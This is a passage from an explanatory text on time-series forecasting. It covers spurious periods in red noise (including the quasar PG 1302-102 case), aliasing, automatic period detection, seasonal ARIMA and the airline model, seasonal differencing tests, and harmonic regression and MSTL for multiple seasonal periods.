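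The band on the correlogram is also too narrow. For this kind of noise, the variance of the autocorrelation at long lags is roughly $(1+\phi^2)/(1-\phi^2)$ times its value for white noise. With $\phi = 0.95$ and 200 values, the band should be about ±0.61 instead of ±0.14.

An analyst should compare a peak with those that persistent noise can produce. One way is to fit a noise model without a period to the data, simulate thousands of series from it at the same measurement times, and run the same search on each. The share of simulations with a peak at least as high as the observed one estimates the chance of a false alarm. The simulated series need the same preparation as the data because smoothing can create waves, as Slutsky showed with moving sums of random numbers.

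### The quasar with a five-year period

A search for pairs of black holes shows how much the choice of noise model matters. A quasar is the bright centre of a galaxy, powered by gas falling into a giant black hole. A quasar whose brightness varies at regular intervals might contain two black holes orbiting each other. In 2015 Graham and colleagues searched 243,486 quasars and reported a period of 5.2 years in one of them, PG 1302-102. Their data covered about ten years, or roughly two cycles.

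Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016), in *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys*, simulated 100,000 series of each of two kinds of red noise and sampled them at the times of the real observations. Between one and two series per thousand looked convincingly periodic, most with periods of 4.0 to 5.3 years. At that rate, a quarter of a million quasars would produce hundreds of false periods. Vaughan and colleagues caution against applying the rate directly to the original search, which used different criteria and often poorer data. The rate rose to about one in 200 when they made the noise slightly smoother, so a small error in the noise model can greatly change the result. They also found that detrending can increase the number of false periods.

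Before running these simulations, they had compared a sine wave with red noise as explanations of the quasar's 290 brightness measurements. The data favoured noise by a factor of more than $10^{60}$. This is strong evidence against a pure sine wave, but a real pair of black holes would probably flicker as well. *Toward the unambiguous identification of supermassive binary black holes through Bayesian inference* (2020) found that red noise plus an oscillation could reproduce the main periodogram peak, while red noise alone could not. But according to *The multi-frequency radio light curve of the sub-pc SMBH binary candidate* (2026), recent studies favour a single black hole whose disc of gas varies in brightness.

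The period claimed for another quasar, SDSS J2320+0024, has less support. It came from a peak at about 260 days that nobody had compared with red noise. Rigamonti, Bertassi and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *Variability in the massive black hole binary candidate SDSS J2320+0024*, using log evidence, the logarithm of the average probability a model gives to the data. The score was −139.2 for red noise, −138.9 for red noise with an oscillation and −238.6 for a purely periodic model, so adding an oscillation to red noise barely improved the score. A peak near 290 days appeared in one colour of light but not in the other. Rigamonti and colleagues do not rule out a pair of black holes, but the brightness record gives no good reason to believe in the period.

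### How many repetitions are enough?

Two cycles are too few to establish an unknown period in persistent noise. In a preliminary test, Vaughan and colleagues found that even exact sine waves were hard to tell from noise when the data covered fewer than two cycles, and fairly easy when they covered about five. Rigamonti and colleagues say that a robust claim usually needs around ten cycles.

Estimating the shape of a repeating pattern also takes several repetitions. In simulations for *Detection of collective and point anomalies* (2025), a method that estimated the seasonal pattern scored 0.89 when the period was 1,000 steps but 0.02 when it was 1,500, the only setting with fewer than five repeats. A version given the pattern in advance scored 0.94 in both cases.

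Five cycles of data is a reasonable minimum and ten is safer, so a weekly period needs five to ten weeks. A forecaster can manage with less if they have another reason to expect the period. For example, two weeks of electricity demand data are weak statistical evidence of a weekly cycle, but people's working weeks are a good reason to expect one.

### Periods created by sparse sampling

Observing more cycles does not help if the measurements are too far apart. Pollock imagines someone who checks the sea level at six every morning and evening. In 14 days, the tide completes 27 cycles, while there are 28 intervals between readings. Each reading therefore comes slightly earlier in the tide's cycle than the last, and the sea appears to rise and fall only once in 14 days. Checking every six hours would reveal the true period.

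This effect is called *aliasing*. Measurements taken every $\Delta$ hours can identify only periods longer than $2\Delta$, a limit known as the Nyquist limit. A shorter period $P$ appears as

$$P_{\text{false}} = \frac{1}{\left|\,1/P - m/\Delta\,\right|}$$

where $m$ is the whole number closest to $\Delta/P$. If a faulty meter recorded a 24-hour demand cycle every 25 hours, the false period would be 600 hours, or 25 days. No statistical test on those readings alone could detect the mistake, because a real 25-day wave would give exactly the same values.

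Gaps in a record can also produce false periods. Telescopes can observe PG 1302-102 for only four or five months a year, and *Multiple periods in the variability of the supermassive black hole binary candidate* (2015) attributed a peak near 300 days to the sampling. Vaughan and colleagues excluded periods of about a year or less from their simulations because the yearly gaps produced many false matches.

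### Automatic detection

A company that monitors thousands of series can't inspect every plot, so it needs an automatic method. AUTOPERIOD, which is widely used, takes candidate periods from the periodogram and keeps those that lie on a hill in the correlogram. This check removes many false candidates, such as a 12-hour harmonic of a daily pattern, which often falls in a valley. AUTOPERIOD then uses the top of the hill as the period, because the correlogram has finer resolution than the periodogram for long periods.

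The check can also reject real periods. Suppose a series is the sum of three equal waves with periods of 20, 50 and 100 steps. At lag 50 the 50-step wave repeats, but the other two are upside down. The autocorrelation is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33, so AUTOPERIOD misses the period of 50.

RobustPeriod, which Wen and colleagues developed at Alibaba, avoids this by separating the waves first:

1. It removes the trend and limits extreme values.
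2. A wavelet transform splits the series into bands of periods, such as 16 to 32 steps, 32 to 64 and 64 to 128.
3. In each promising band, it applies Fisher's test to a periodogram that gives less weight to outliers.
4. It calculates an autocorrelation function from that periodogram and accepts the typical distance between peaks as the period if it agrees with the candidate.

The table gives F1 scores from Wen and colleagues. F1 combines the share of reported periods that are real with the share of real periods found, and a perfect score is 1. A reported period counted as correct if it was within 2 per cent of the true one. Siegel's method extends Fisher's test to several peaks, and Wavelet-Fisher applies Fisher's test to separate wavelet bands.

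| Method | Three sine waves, mild noise | Three sine waves, stronger noise | Yahoo-A3 | Yahoo-A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPERIOD | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Siegel | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wavelet-Fisher | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| RobustPeriod | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

RobustPeriod leads by a wide margin on the sine waves but only a small one on the Yahoo benchmark, whose series have periods of 12, 24 and 168 steps. On 82 real series with one period each, it found the exact period 60 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for the best alternative. All of these test series had at least one period, so the scores do not measure how often the method would wrongly report a period in red noise.

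Researchers are still changing the basic tools. Chen and Song (2025), in *Asymmetric Huber Periodogram*, propose a periodogram that can weight errors above and below the fitted wave differently, with its own Fisher-type test. Müller (2025), in *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, reports from work at Microsoft that programs for finding a series' period give widely varying results, and that researchers often don't name the method they used in their papers.

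## How do ARIMA models use values from earlier seasons?

ARIMA models forecast a series from a weighted combination of its past values and past forecast errors. Their seasonal versions also include values from one or more periods back. The simplest forecast of this kind, the *seasonal naive forecast*, copies the value from one period earlier, so the forecast for next January is last January's figure. If the horizon is longer than one period, the forecast repeats the values from the last observed period.

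### What copying costs

Take a stationary series with variance $\sigma^2$, measured as deviations from its mean, and let $\rho$ be its autocorrelation at lag $m$, the length of the period. The error of copying is $x_t - x_{t-m}$. Each of the two values has variance $\sigma^2$, and their covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$, which gives the formula used earlier for the sunspots:

$$E\left[(x_t - x_{t-m})^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

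Always forecasting the mean gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. Copying and forecasting the mean both multiply last season's deviation by a weight $c$, with $c = 1$ for copying and $c = 0$ for the mean. For any $c$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1 + c^2 - 2c\rho)$. Its derivative, $2\sigma^2(c - \rho)$, is zero at $c = \rho$, so the best forecast from this single lag is $\rho x_{t-m}$, with an error of $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$.

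| Forecast | Expected squared error | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the value one period back | $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ | $0.40\sigma^2$ | $1.40\sigma^2$ |
| Forecast the mean | $\sigma^2$ | $1.00\sigma^2$ | $1.00\sigma^2$ |
| Best single-lag forecast | $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$ | $0.36\sigma^2$ | $0.91\sigma^2$ |

Copying last year's value always gives a higher expected squared error than the best single-lag forecast, by a factor of $2/(1+\rho)$, but the difference is small when the correlation $\rho$ is high. Suppose last January was 50 above the mean. The best forecast for this January is 40 above the mean if $\rho = 0.8$, but only 15 above if $\rho = 0.3$, because most of last year's excess was then probably chance.

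*Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) points out that more than 30 years earlier, meteorologists had published the conditions under which copying beats the mean and had shown that a mixture of the two beats both. Murphy was surprised that these results had so little influence on how forecasters judged their work.

Space weather is a good real-world test because the correlation there is close to 0.5, the break-even point for copying. The Sun rotates about once every 27 days as seen from Earth, so a stream of fast solar wind often returns after that interval. In *A 27 day persistence model of near-Earth solar wind conditions*, Owens, Challen and colleagues (2013) used data from 1963 to 2012 and forecast each hour's conditions by copying the value from 27 days earlier. For wind speed, copying gave a squared error 48 per cent lower than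 drawing values at random from the same overall distribution.

The 48 per cent reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because a random draw has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$. The reduction leaves about $1.04\sigma^2$, slightly more than the error of always forecasting the average speed. That constant forecast can't predict when a fast stream will arrive, though, and Owens and colleagues didn't want it as their reference. The reduction was larger (58 per cent) when there were few sunspots and smaller (40 per cent) when there were many. They also scored the forecasts on whether they captured the main structures in the solar wind, and by that measure copying did better than the physics-based models throughout the solar cycle.

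### The three parts of ARIMA

ARIMA stands for *autoregressive integrated moving average*. The autoregressive part works like the equation that Yule fitted to sunspots, with any number of lags.

The "integrated" part of ARIMA refers to differencing. If a series has a trend, the forecaster models its changes, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, and adds the forecast changes back to the last observed level. *ARIMA Models*, a chapter of an online time series course, shows that differencing once turns a straight-line trend into a constant, and differencing twice does the same for a quadratic trend.

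The moving average part, despite its name, uses past forecast errors. With one such term, the model is

$$x_t = e_t - \theta e_{t-1}$$

where $e_t$ is the part of $x_t$ that the model could not predict. Nobody observes these errors directly. The software runs through the record from the beginning, makes a forecast for each step and subtracts it from the actual value. Some programs write the equation with a plus sign, which reverses the sign of the reported coefficient.

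Past errors are useful because they let a model treat part of an unexpected change as temporary. For example, a model with one difference and one past error term has the form $x_t = x_{t-1} + e_t - \theta e_{t-1}$. If $\theta = 0.4$, the last forecast was 100 and the actual value was 110, then the error is 10 and the next forecast is 110 − 0.4 × 10 = 106. The forecast rises by 60 per cent of the error, and the model treats the rest as temporary. This is the same as *simple exponential smoothing*, in which each new forecast moves part of the way from the old forecast to the latest value.

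The notation ARIMA($p$, $d$, $q$) gives the number of autoregressive terms, differences and error terms. A seasonal model has a second bracket, ($P$, $D$, $Q$)$_m$, that counts the same three things at multiples of the period $m$. In monthly data, one seasonal autoregressive term gives

$$x_t = \Phi x_{t-12} + e_t$$

which is the best single-lag forecast from the table, with $\Phi = \rho$. The autocorrelation is $\Phi$ at lag 12, $\Phi^2$ at lag 24 and so on, and zero at all other lags.

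A *seasonal difference* is the value minus the value one seasonal period earlier, which for monthly data is $x_t - x_{t-12}$. If a model consists of only one seasonal difference, then $x_t = x_{t-12} + e_t$, where $e_t$ is a random shock, and the forecast is the value from the same month last year. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, notes that the seasonal naive forecast is optimal for this process. Each January's value is the previous January's value, including any one-off effects, plus a new shock.

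### Why lags 1, 12 and 13 appear together

Most series depend on both the recent past and the same season last year. Seasonal ARIMA models combine the two by multiplication. Let $B$ be an operator that moves a series back one step, so that $Bx_t = x_{t-1}$ and $B^{12}x_t = x_{t-12}$. A model with one ordinary and one seasonal autoregressive term is

$$(1-\phi B)(1-\Phi B^{12})\,x_t = e_t$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $1 - \phi B - \Phi B^{12} + \phi\Phi B^{13}$, and therefore

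$$x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \Phi x_{t-12} - \phi\Phi x_{t-13} + e_t$$

The lag of 13 months does not mean that anything repeats every 13 months. It is there to prevent double counting, which is easier to see after moving some terms:

$$x_t - \Phi x_{t-12} = \phi\,(x_{t-1} - \Phi x_{t-13}) + e_t$$

The bracket on the right is the difference between last month's value and the value predicted for it from the same month a year earlier. The model adds a fraction $\phi$ of that difference to its prediction for this month.

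Penn State's *Seasonal Models* uses sales of cooling fans as an illustration, and $\phi = 0.6$ and $\Phi = 0.5$ as sample coefficients. Suppose sales were 20 above the mean last August, 8 above last July and 10 above this July. Half of last August's figure is 10. Half of last July's figure is 4, so this July was 6 higher than last July's sales alone would predict, and 60 per cent of that is 3.6. Adding 10 and 3.6 gives an August forecast of 13.6 above the mean. Without the lag-13 term the forecast would be 16, because the 60 per cent would apply to all 10 of this July's figure, including the 4 predicted from the previous summer.

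The multiplication also leaves only two coefficients to estimate, while an unrestricted autoregression reaching back 13 months has 13. But the model uses the same $\phi$ for every month, which can be wrong, just as using one set of coefficients for all hours would be wrong for the Nordic electricity prices described earlier.

Multiplying two moving-average factors has a similar effect. The product $(1-\theta B)(1-\Theta B^{12})$ has terms at lags 1, 12 and 13, but the series also has a non-zero autocorrelation at lag 11 because $x_t$ and $x_{t-11}$ both contain the error $e_{t-12}$, which is twelve steps before $x_t$ and one step before $x_{t-11}$. Small peaks at 11 and 13 months beside a large one at 12 therefore do not by themselves indicate two extra cycles.

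### The airline model

The best-known seasonal ARIMA model comes from Box and Jenkins, who fitted it to monthly numbers of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. Traffic peaked every summer, and the peaks grew as total traffic grew, so Box and Jenkins modelled the logarithm of the series. Differences between logarithms correspond to proportional changes, which stay about the same size as traffic increases.

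With $y_t$ for the logarithm, the *airline model* is ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$:

$$(1-B)(1-B^{12})\,y_t = (1-\theta B)(1-\Theta B^{12})\,e_t$$

It has one ordinary difference, one seasonal difference and one error term of each kind. Expanding both sides gives

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + y_{t-12} - y_{t-13} + e_t - \theta e_{t-1} - \Theta e_{t-12} + \theta\Theta e_{t-13}$$

To forecast January 1961, we need the passenger numbers for December 1960, January 1960 and December 1959. SAS's *Seasonal Model for the Airline Series*, an example from the manual of a statistics program, lists all 144 monthly values, and these three are 432, 417 and 405 (in thousands). Leaving out the error terms and turning sums of logarithms back into products, the forecast is

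$$\frac{432 \times 417}{405} = 444.8$$

Traffic rose by 3.0 per cent from December 1959 to January 1960, and this forecast applies the same rise to the December 1960 figure. The seasonal naive forecast of 417 leaves out a year of growth.

The error terms require estimates of $\theta$ and $\Theta$, which the current SAS manual gives as 0.402 and 0.557. Running the model through the whole series with these coefficients produces the three errors in the equation.

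| Month | Model's error | Coefficient | Effect on January 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | −1.5% | −0.402 | +0.6% |
| January 1960 | −0.4% | −0.557 | +0.2% |
| December 1959 | +1.9% | +0.224 | +0.4% |

Together they raise the forecast by about 1.3 per cent, from 445 to 450.

In effect, the seasonal error terms replace last year's rise of 3.0 per cent with a weighted average of the December-to-January rises in every year on record. Last year's rise has a weight of $1-\Theta$, or 44 per cent. The rises in the two years before that, 6.8 and then 1.2 per cent, have weights of 25 and 14 per cent. The weighted average over all years is 3.6 per cent. This change alone would put January at 448.

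The remaining increase comes from the ordinary error term. The model's forecast for December 1960 was about 438 thousand passengers, but only 432 thousand flew. With $\theta = 0.402$, the model treats 40 per cent of the shortfall as temporary and adds it back, raising the forecast to 450 thousand.

The series ends in December 1960, so January 1960 is a better month for checking the method.

| Method | January 1960 | January 1961 |
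|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 360 | 417 |
| Airline model without error terms | 433 | 445 |
| Airline model with error terms | 419 | 450 |
| Actual | 417 | not in the data |

Without the error terms, the forecast for January 1960 was far too high because it relied entirely on the unusually large rise in January 1959. Averaging over earlier years corrected most of the overestimate.

The error terms improve the forecasts across the series as a whole. Without them, the typical error is 4.6 per cent, which is the standard deviation that SAS reports for the twice-differenced logarithms. With them, it is 3.7 per cent, so the mean squared error falls by about a third. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, so they probably make it look slightly more accurate than it is. With an error of 3.7 per cent, a 95 per cent interval for January 1961 runs from about 419 to 484, so the difference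 between 445 and 450 is minor for any one month.

The correlations in the data also support the model. With these coefficients, the twice-differenced series should have autocorrelations of −0.35 at lag 1, −0.43 at lag 12 and 0.15 at lags 11 and 13. The values in the data are −0.34 at lag 1, −0.39 at lag 12, 0.06 at lag 11 and 0.15 at lag 13.

### Forecasts built on forecasts

The equation for February 1961 includes the January value, which hasn't been observed yet, so the forecaster uses the January forecast of 450 instead. The January error is also unknown, so the forecaster sets it to its expected value of zero, and that term drops out. The forecaster repeats these steps for each later month.

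For the rest of 1961, the value twelve months back is still an observation, but for January 1962 it is a forecast. The model calculates January 1962 from December 1961 (a forecast of 477), January 1961 (a forecast of 450) and December 1960 (the observed 432). The ratio formula gives 477 × 450/432, or about 497, and the one known error that still enters the calculation reduces this to 496. From February 1962 onwards, all three inputs are forecasts and no known errors remain.

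*Seasonal Models*, a chapter of Cryer and Chan's time series textbook, shows that the forecasts follow a straight line plus a repeating seasonal pattern. For the airline data, the forecast for each month of 1962 is 10 per cent above the forecast for the same month of 1961, and the forecasts for 1963 are another 10 per cent higher. The slope and the pattern change only when new observations arrive, and recent observations affect them more than old ones. A regression on a fixed trend and fixed monthly averages would give roughly equal weight to observations from 1949 and 1960.

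The airline model's forecasts become less certain further ahead because the errors of many months accumulate. A shock of 1 per cent this month moves the forecasts for each of the following eleven months by 0.6 per cent. By the model's formula, the standard error rises from 3.7 per cent at one month to about 8 per cent at a year and 14 per cent at two years.

In a stationary seasonal model, the seasonal pattern in the forecasts fades to nothing at long horizons. For example, in the model $x_t = \Phi x_{t-12} + e_t$ with $\Phi = 0.8$, a January 50 above the mean leads to forecasts of 40, 32 and 25.6 above it for the next three Januaries. A seasonal difference prevents this fading. Penn State fits ARIMA(1,0,0)(0,1,1)$_{12}$, which includes a seasonal difference, to 600 months of flow in the Colorado River, and the forecasts for the peak month are 3.53 in the first year and 3.52 in the second.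 A lasting pattern is much more sensible for a river fed by melting snow every spring.

### Averaging over earlier seasons

In the earlier example of an exact daily pattern with noise, copying the value from one earlier day gave an error of $0.40\sigma^2$, and averaging the values from ten days reduced it to $0.22\sigma^2$. The best forecast from a single lag only reduces it to $0.36\sigma^2$.

ARIMA models can average over seasons with just one coefficient. Take a seasonal difference and a seasonal error term:

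$$x_t = x_{t-12} + e_t - \Theta e_{t-12}$$

The forecast for next January is last January's value minus $\Theta$ times last January's error. Since the error is the actual value $x_{t-12}$ minus the forecast $F_{t-12}$, we can rewrite this as

$$F_t = \alpha x_{t-12} + (1-\alpha)F_{t-12}, \qquad \alpha = 1-\Theta$$

Forecasters also call this formula *seasonal exponential smoothing*, and notes from Southern Methodist University give the same correspondence between $\alpha$ and $\Theta$. The method keeps a separate running average for each month. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that last January has weight $\alpha$, the January before it has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and so on back to the start of the record.

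With $\alpha = 1$ this is the seasonal naive forecast, and with a small $\alpha$ it is close to a plain average of all earlier Januaries. If the pattern is fixed and the noise has variance $v$, the expected squared error is $2v/(2-\alpha)$. For the daily example, $v$ is $0.20\sigma^2$, so $\alpha = 0.2$ gives an error of $0.22\sigma^2$, about the same as the error from averaging ten days.

Fitted models differ widely in how much weight they put on the latest year. The weight is 44 per cent for the airline series. For carbon dioxide at Alert in the Canadian Arctic, Cryer and Chan estimate $\Theta$ at 0.82, which gives the latest year 18 per cent. The Colorado River model has a $\Theta$ of 0.88, which gives the latest year only 12 per cent, since one wet spring is weak evidence about the next.

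Most software offers a fuller version of seasonal smoothing that tracks the overall level as well as the season. In SAS's *Forecasting Process Details*, the level $L$ and the seasonal component $S$ both change in response to the latest error $e_t$:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-m} + \delta(1-\alpha)e_t$$

Suppose a shop's sales have a level of 100 and January is usually 20 higher. The forecast for January is 120, but actual sales are 130. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the level rises by 3 to 103 and the January component rises by 1.4 to 21.4. The February forecast therefore rises by 3 and next January's by 4.4. *Winters' method* adds a third equation for the slope of the trend.

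Each of these additive methods has an exact ARIMA equivalent with a seasonal difference, an ordinary difference and restricted error terms. The equivalent of the level-and-season version resembles the airline model. If $\theta = 1-\alpha$ and $\Theta = 1-\delta$, the two models have the same coefficients at lags 1 and 13, but their coefficients at lag 12 differ by $\alpha\delta$. This difference affects long forecasts, because the smoothing method repeats the same year indefinitely while the airline model continues the growth.

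Exponential smoothing models that multiply the level by a seasonal factor have no ARIMA equivalent. They suit series whose seasonal swings grow with the level, like the airline data, though taking logarithms first also handles this. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* compares a multiplicative smoothing model with a seasonal ARIMA model on quarterly cement production. ARIMA fitted the training years slightly better, but the smoothing model's error on the later test years was 8 per cent lower (0.184 against 0.200). This is only one series, so it doesn't show that smoothing is better in general.

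### Fixed patterns and wandering ones

The right weight on the latest season depends on whether the seasonal pattern is fixed or changes over the years. A fixed pattern has the same expected value every January, apart from any trend. In a wandering pattern, each January's seasonal component $S_t$ starts from the previous January's and moves by a random amount $u_t$:

$$x_t = S_t + n_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-12} + u_t$$

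Here $n_t$ is noise that affects only one month. When a seasonal pattern wanders, January values have no normal level to return to. For example, if people gradually start to take holidays in winter, a low point in the year could slowly become a high one.

The seasonal difference of this series is $u_t + n_t - n_{t-12}$, which has the same autocorrelations as a model with one seasonal error term. If the noise has ten times the variance of the movements in the pattern, $\Theta$ is 0.73 and the latest year has a weight of 27 per cent. As the movements shrink, $\Theta$ approaches 1 and the forecast approaches an equal average of all years. If there is no noise, $\Theta$ is 0 and copying the latest year's value is optimal.

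Carbon dioxide levels at Alert don't follow a fixed pattern, although they appear to on a plot. They are high every winter and low every summer, on top of a steady rise. Cryer and Chan report that a model with a straight line plus a fixed average for each month leaves errors with strong autocorrelation at many lags. A model that uses an ordinary and a seasonal difference, with one error term of each kind, leaves almost no autocorrelation.

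Forecasters commonly use three tests to decide whether to take a seasonal difference. Their starting assumptions differ, which matters because a test's starting assumption is rejected only if the data contradict it strongly enough.

- **HEGY** (Hylleberg, Engle, Granger and Yoo, 1990) starts by assuming that the pattern wanders. It tests waves of different lengths separately. For quarterly data, $1-B^4$ factors into $(1-B)(1+B)(1+B^2)$, whose three parts correspond to the trend, a wave lasting two quarters and a wave lasting four. The test can find that one wave is stable and another wanders.
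- **Canova–Hansen** (1995) starts by assuming that the pattern is fixed, and recommends a difference only if the data show that it has changed.
- **OCSB** (Osborn, Chui, Smith and Birchenhall, 1988) starts by assuming that the series needs a seasonal difference. It applies both differences, then checks whether the result depends on the ordinary change $x_{t-m} - x_{t-m-1}$ one period earlier. If the pattern is fixed, an unusually large rise last January tends to precede a smaller one this January, so the coefficient is negative. In the version by Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild, in *Number of differences required for a stationary series*, the test statistic for monthly data has to fall below about −1.80 to reject the difference.

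The tests can easily disagree when the record is short. Ten years of monthly data contain only ten Januaries, which may be too few to reject either starting assumption. Using OCSB or HEGY would then lead to a seasonal difference, while using Canova–Hansen would not. *ARIMA Models* makes this point about the tests for ordinary differences, and warns that starting from the assumption that a series wanders leads people to difference it even where this doesn't clearly help.

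The software of Hyndman and colleagues no longer uses any of the three by default. It splits the series into a trend, a seasonal component and a remainder, and calculates the seasonal strength, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the remainder to the variance of the sum of the seasonal component and the remainder. It takes a seasonal difference if the strength is above 0.64, a threshold they chose because it gave the most accurate forecasts on two large collections of series from forecasting competitions. The rule measures how strong a pattern is, not whether it wanders. The exact daily pattern with 80 per cent of the variance has a strength of 0.8, so the software would take a difference even though the pattern never changes.

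### The cost of an unnecessary difference

Suppose a monthly series consists of a fixed pattern that repeats every 12 months plus independent noise $n_t$ with variance $v$. If the forecaster knows the pattern, the expected squared error is $v$. The seasonal difference removes the pattern but leaves $n_t - n_{t-12}$, which has variance $2v$. A model that uses only this difference forecasts each month with the value from a year earlier, so its expected squared error is twice as large.

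Differencing also creates a correlation. Values of $n_t - n_{t-12}$ one year apart share one noise term with opposite signs, so their correlation is −0.5. An analyst who saw only the differenced series would find a strong negative pseudo-period at lag 12 that comes entirely from the subtraction.

The model's uncertainty estimate is also wrong. The model treats the variance $2v$ as the result of permanent shocks, which add up from year to year, so its estimated error variance five years ahead is $10v$. The actual error variance from copying a fixed pattern is $2v$ at any distance, so the five-year prediction interval is more than twice as wide as it should be.

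A seasonal error term can remove most of this added error. With $\Theta$ close to 1, the model averages over many years and its squared error returns almost to $v$. Removing all of the added error requires $\Theta = 1, but then the weights on older years no longer shrink and the errors can't be calculated from past data in the usual way. It is also difficult to estimate a coefficient close to 1 from a few years of data. Each seasonal difference also shortens the series by one period. The airline series loses 13 of its 144 values to its two differences, while the same differences would remove 13 of the 36 values in a three-year monthly record.

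Failing to take a needed seasonal difference can be worse than taking an unnecessary one. If the seasonal pattern wanders and there is no other noise, copying last January's value gives a squared error equal to the variance of one year's movement. Averaging the last ten Januaries gives a squared error 3.85 times as large, because the average includes older values that the pattern has moved away from, and averaging more years increases the error further. An unnecessary difference at most doubles the squared error of a forecast within the next year, and a seasonal error term can remove most of that increase. When the tests disagree, using both a seasonal difference and a seasonal error term is usually safer.

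## What if a series has several periods, or one that is not a whole number of steps?

A seasonal ARIMA model normally has one period, which must be a whole number of steps. Hourly electricity demand has a daily period of 24 hours, a weekly period of 168 hours, and a yearly period that averages 365.25 days, or 8,766 hours. No lag of about a year matches all three. A lag of 8,766 hours is 365 days and six hours, so it pairs nine in the morning with three in the morning. A lag of 8,760 hours, or 365 days, matches the hour but not the weekday. A lag of 8,736 hours, or 52 weeks, matches the hour and the weekday, but the date is off by a day or two.

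Weekly data have a similar problem, because a year contains about 52.18 weeks. A pattern that repeats every 52 weeks slips by 1.25 days a year, so after ten years it is 12.5 days off unless the model keeps adjusting it. The shortest period that is a whole number of both weeks and average years is 1,461 weeks, or 28 years.

### Why long periods cause trouble

Exponential smoothing keeps a seasonal value for every phase and has to estimate a starting value for each. A period of $m$ steps requires $m-1$ starting estimates, which is 11 for monthly data with a yearly pattern but 8,765 for hourly data. Three years of hourly data contain each hour of the year only three times, so there would be very little data behind each estimate. *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles* warns that so many parameters can make a model noisy and unstable. The standard smoothing function in the statistics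 language R does not accept periods above 24.

ARIMA models have few coefficients at any period, but long periods require a lot of computation. According to OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression*, R's ARIMA functions accept periods up to 350 but usually run out of memory above about 200. When a model has seasonal coefficients, R's standard routine builds a table whose size grows with roughly the fourth power of the longest lag, so doubling the period requires about 16 times as much memory.

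A yearly difference in daily data also ignores useful data. It compares 8 June with only one day from the previous year, although 7 and 9 June of that year would be nearly as informative.

### Chosen lags and indicators

OTexts' *Complex seasonality* uses counts of calls to a large North American bank, taken every five minutes on weekdays over 33 weeks in 2003. The call centre was open from 7 a.m. to 9:05 p.m., which gives 169 intervals a day and 845 in a five-day week. The calls follow a strong daily pattern and a weak weekly one, which comes mainly from busier Mondays.

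One remedy is to regress each value on a few lags that the forecaster picks:

$$x_t = c + \phi_1 x_{t-1} + \phi_2 x_{t-169} + \phi_3 x_{t-845} + e_t$$

This has only four coefficients. Nights and weekends are missing from the record, so the value 169 steps before Monday at nine is from Friday at nine and will usually be too low. The value at lag 845 is from the previous Monday at nine. Lag 845 is also available for every interval of the coming week, while lag 169 is available only for the first day and lag 1 only for the first five minutes. After that, the model has to use its own forecasts for the two shorter lags.

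Another remedy is to give each phase an *indicator*, a variable $D_{j,t}$ that is 1 at phase $j$ and 0 at all other times:

$$x_t = \sum_{j=1}^{845} \beta_j D_{j,t} + e_t$$

Each of the 845 coefficients is the average of all past values at that point in the week. If the pattern is fixed and the noise is independent with variance $v$, averaging $k$ weeks gives an expected squared error of $v(1 + 1/k)$, which is $1.5v$ after two weeks and $1.03v$ after 33. A forecaster with a short record can use 173 coefficients instead, 169 for the time of day and four for the weekday, but this forces every day to have the same shape. Indicators also need a period that is a whole number of steps, because otherwise the phases do not line up from one cycle to the next.

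### Sine and cosine terms

*Harmonic regression* describes the pattern with waves instead of separate values. OTexts fits this model to the square root of the number of calls, which keeps the forecasts from going below zero:

$$x_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(a_k \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{169} + b_k \cos\frac{2\pi k t}{169}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(p_k \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{845} + q_k \cos\frac{2\pi k t}{845}\right) + \eta_t$$

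The ten daily pairs have 20 coefficients and the four weekly pairs have eight. OTexts specifies five weekly pairs, but the fifth would duplicate a daily pair because five cycles a week is the same as one cycle a day. The last term, $\eta_t$, is an ARIMA model without differences that covers busy or quiet spells and has four coefficients. The constant brings the total to 33.

Using 84 daily pairs would reproduce any daily pattern exactly, but would need as many coefficients as indicators do. Ten pairs give a smoother curve. The fastest of these waves lasts 16.9 steps, or about 85 minutes, so the model would blur a jump in calls within five minutes. The four weekly pairs all have periods longer than a day. They can raise the whole of Monday, but the model would need faster weekly waves to give Monday a different shape.

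Forecasters often choose the number of pairs using the AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. OTexts finds that the AICc tends to select too many pairs when periods are long, and chose the numbers for the bank by judgement.

A period in this formula can be any positive number. For weekly data, replacing 169 with 52.18 keeps the waves aligned with the calendar. The formula reduces the number of coefficients most when periods are long. For half-hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, OTexts uses ten daily, five weekly and three yearly pairs. These have 36 coefficients, while a year has about 17,532 half-hours. The model also includes temperature and working days, but its errors still contain a lot of structure.

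The main drawback is that the waves never change. OTexts considers this minor, since seasonal patterns are usually very stable, except in long series. It does matter for carbon dioxide at Alert, where fixed monthly averages fitted badly.

### Splitting the series into parts

Decomposition estimates each pattern separately and then forecasts the parts. Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2021), in *MSTL*, extend an older method called STL, which handles one period, to several:

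$$x_t = S^{(1)}_t + S^{(2)}_t + T_t + R_t$$

For the bank, $S^{(1)}$ is the daily pattern, $S^{(2)}$ the weekly pattern, $T$ the trend and $R$ the remainder. To find a daily pattern, STL takes all the values at one time of day, such as nine o'clock, and smooths them from day to day. It does the same for every other time of day. MSTL repeats this for each period:

1. It estimates the daily pattern and subtracts it.
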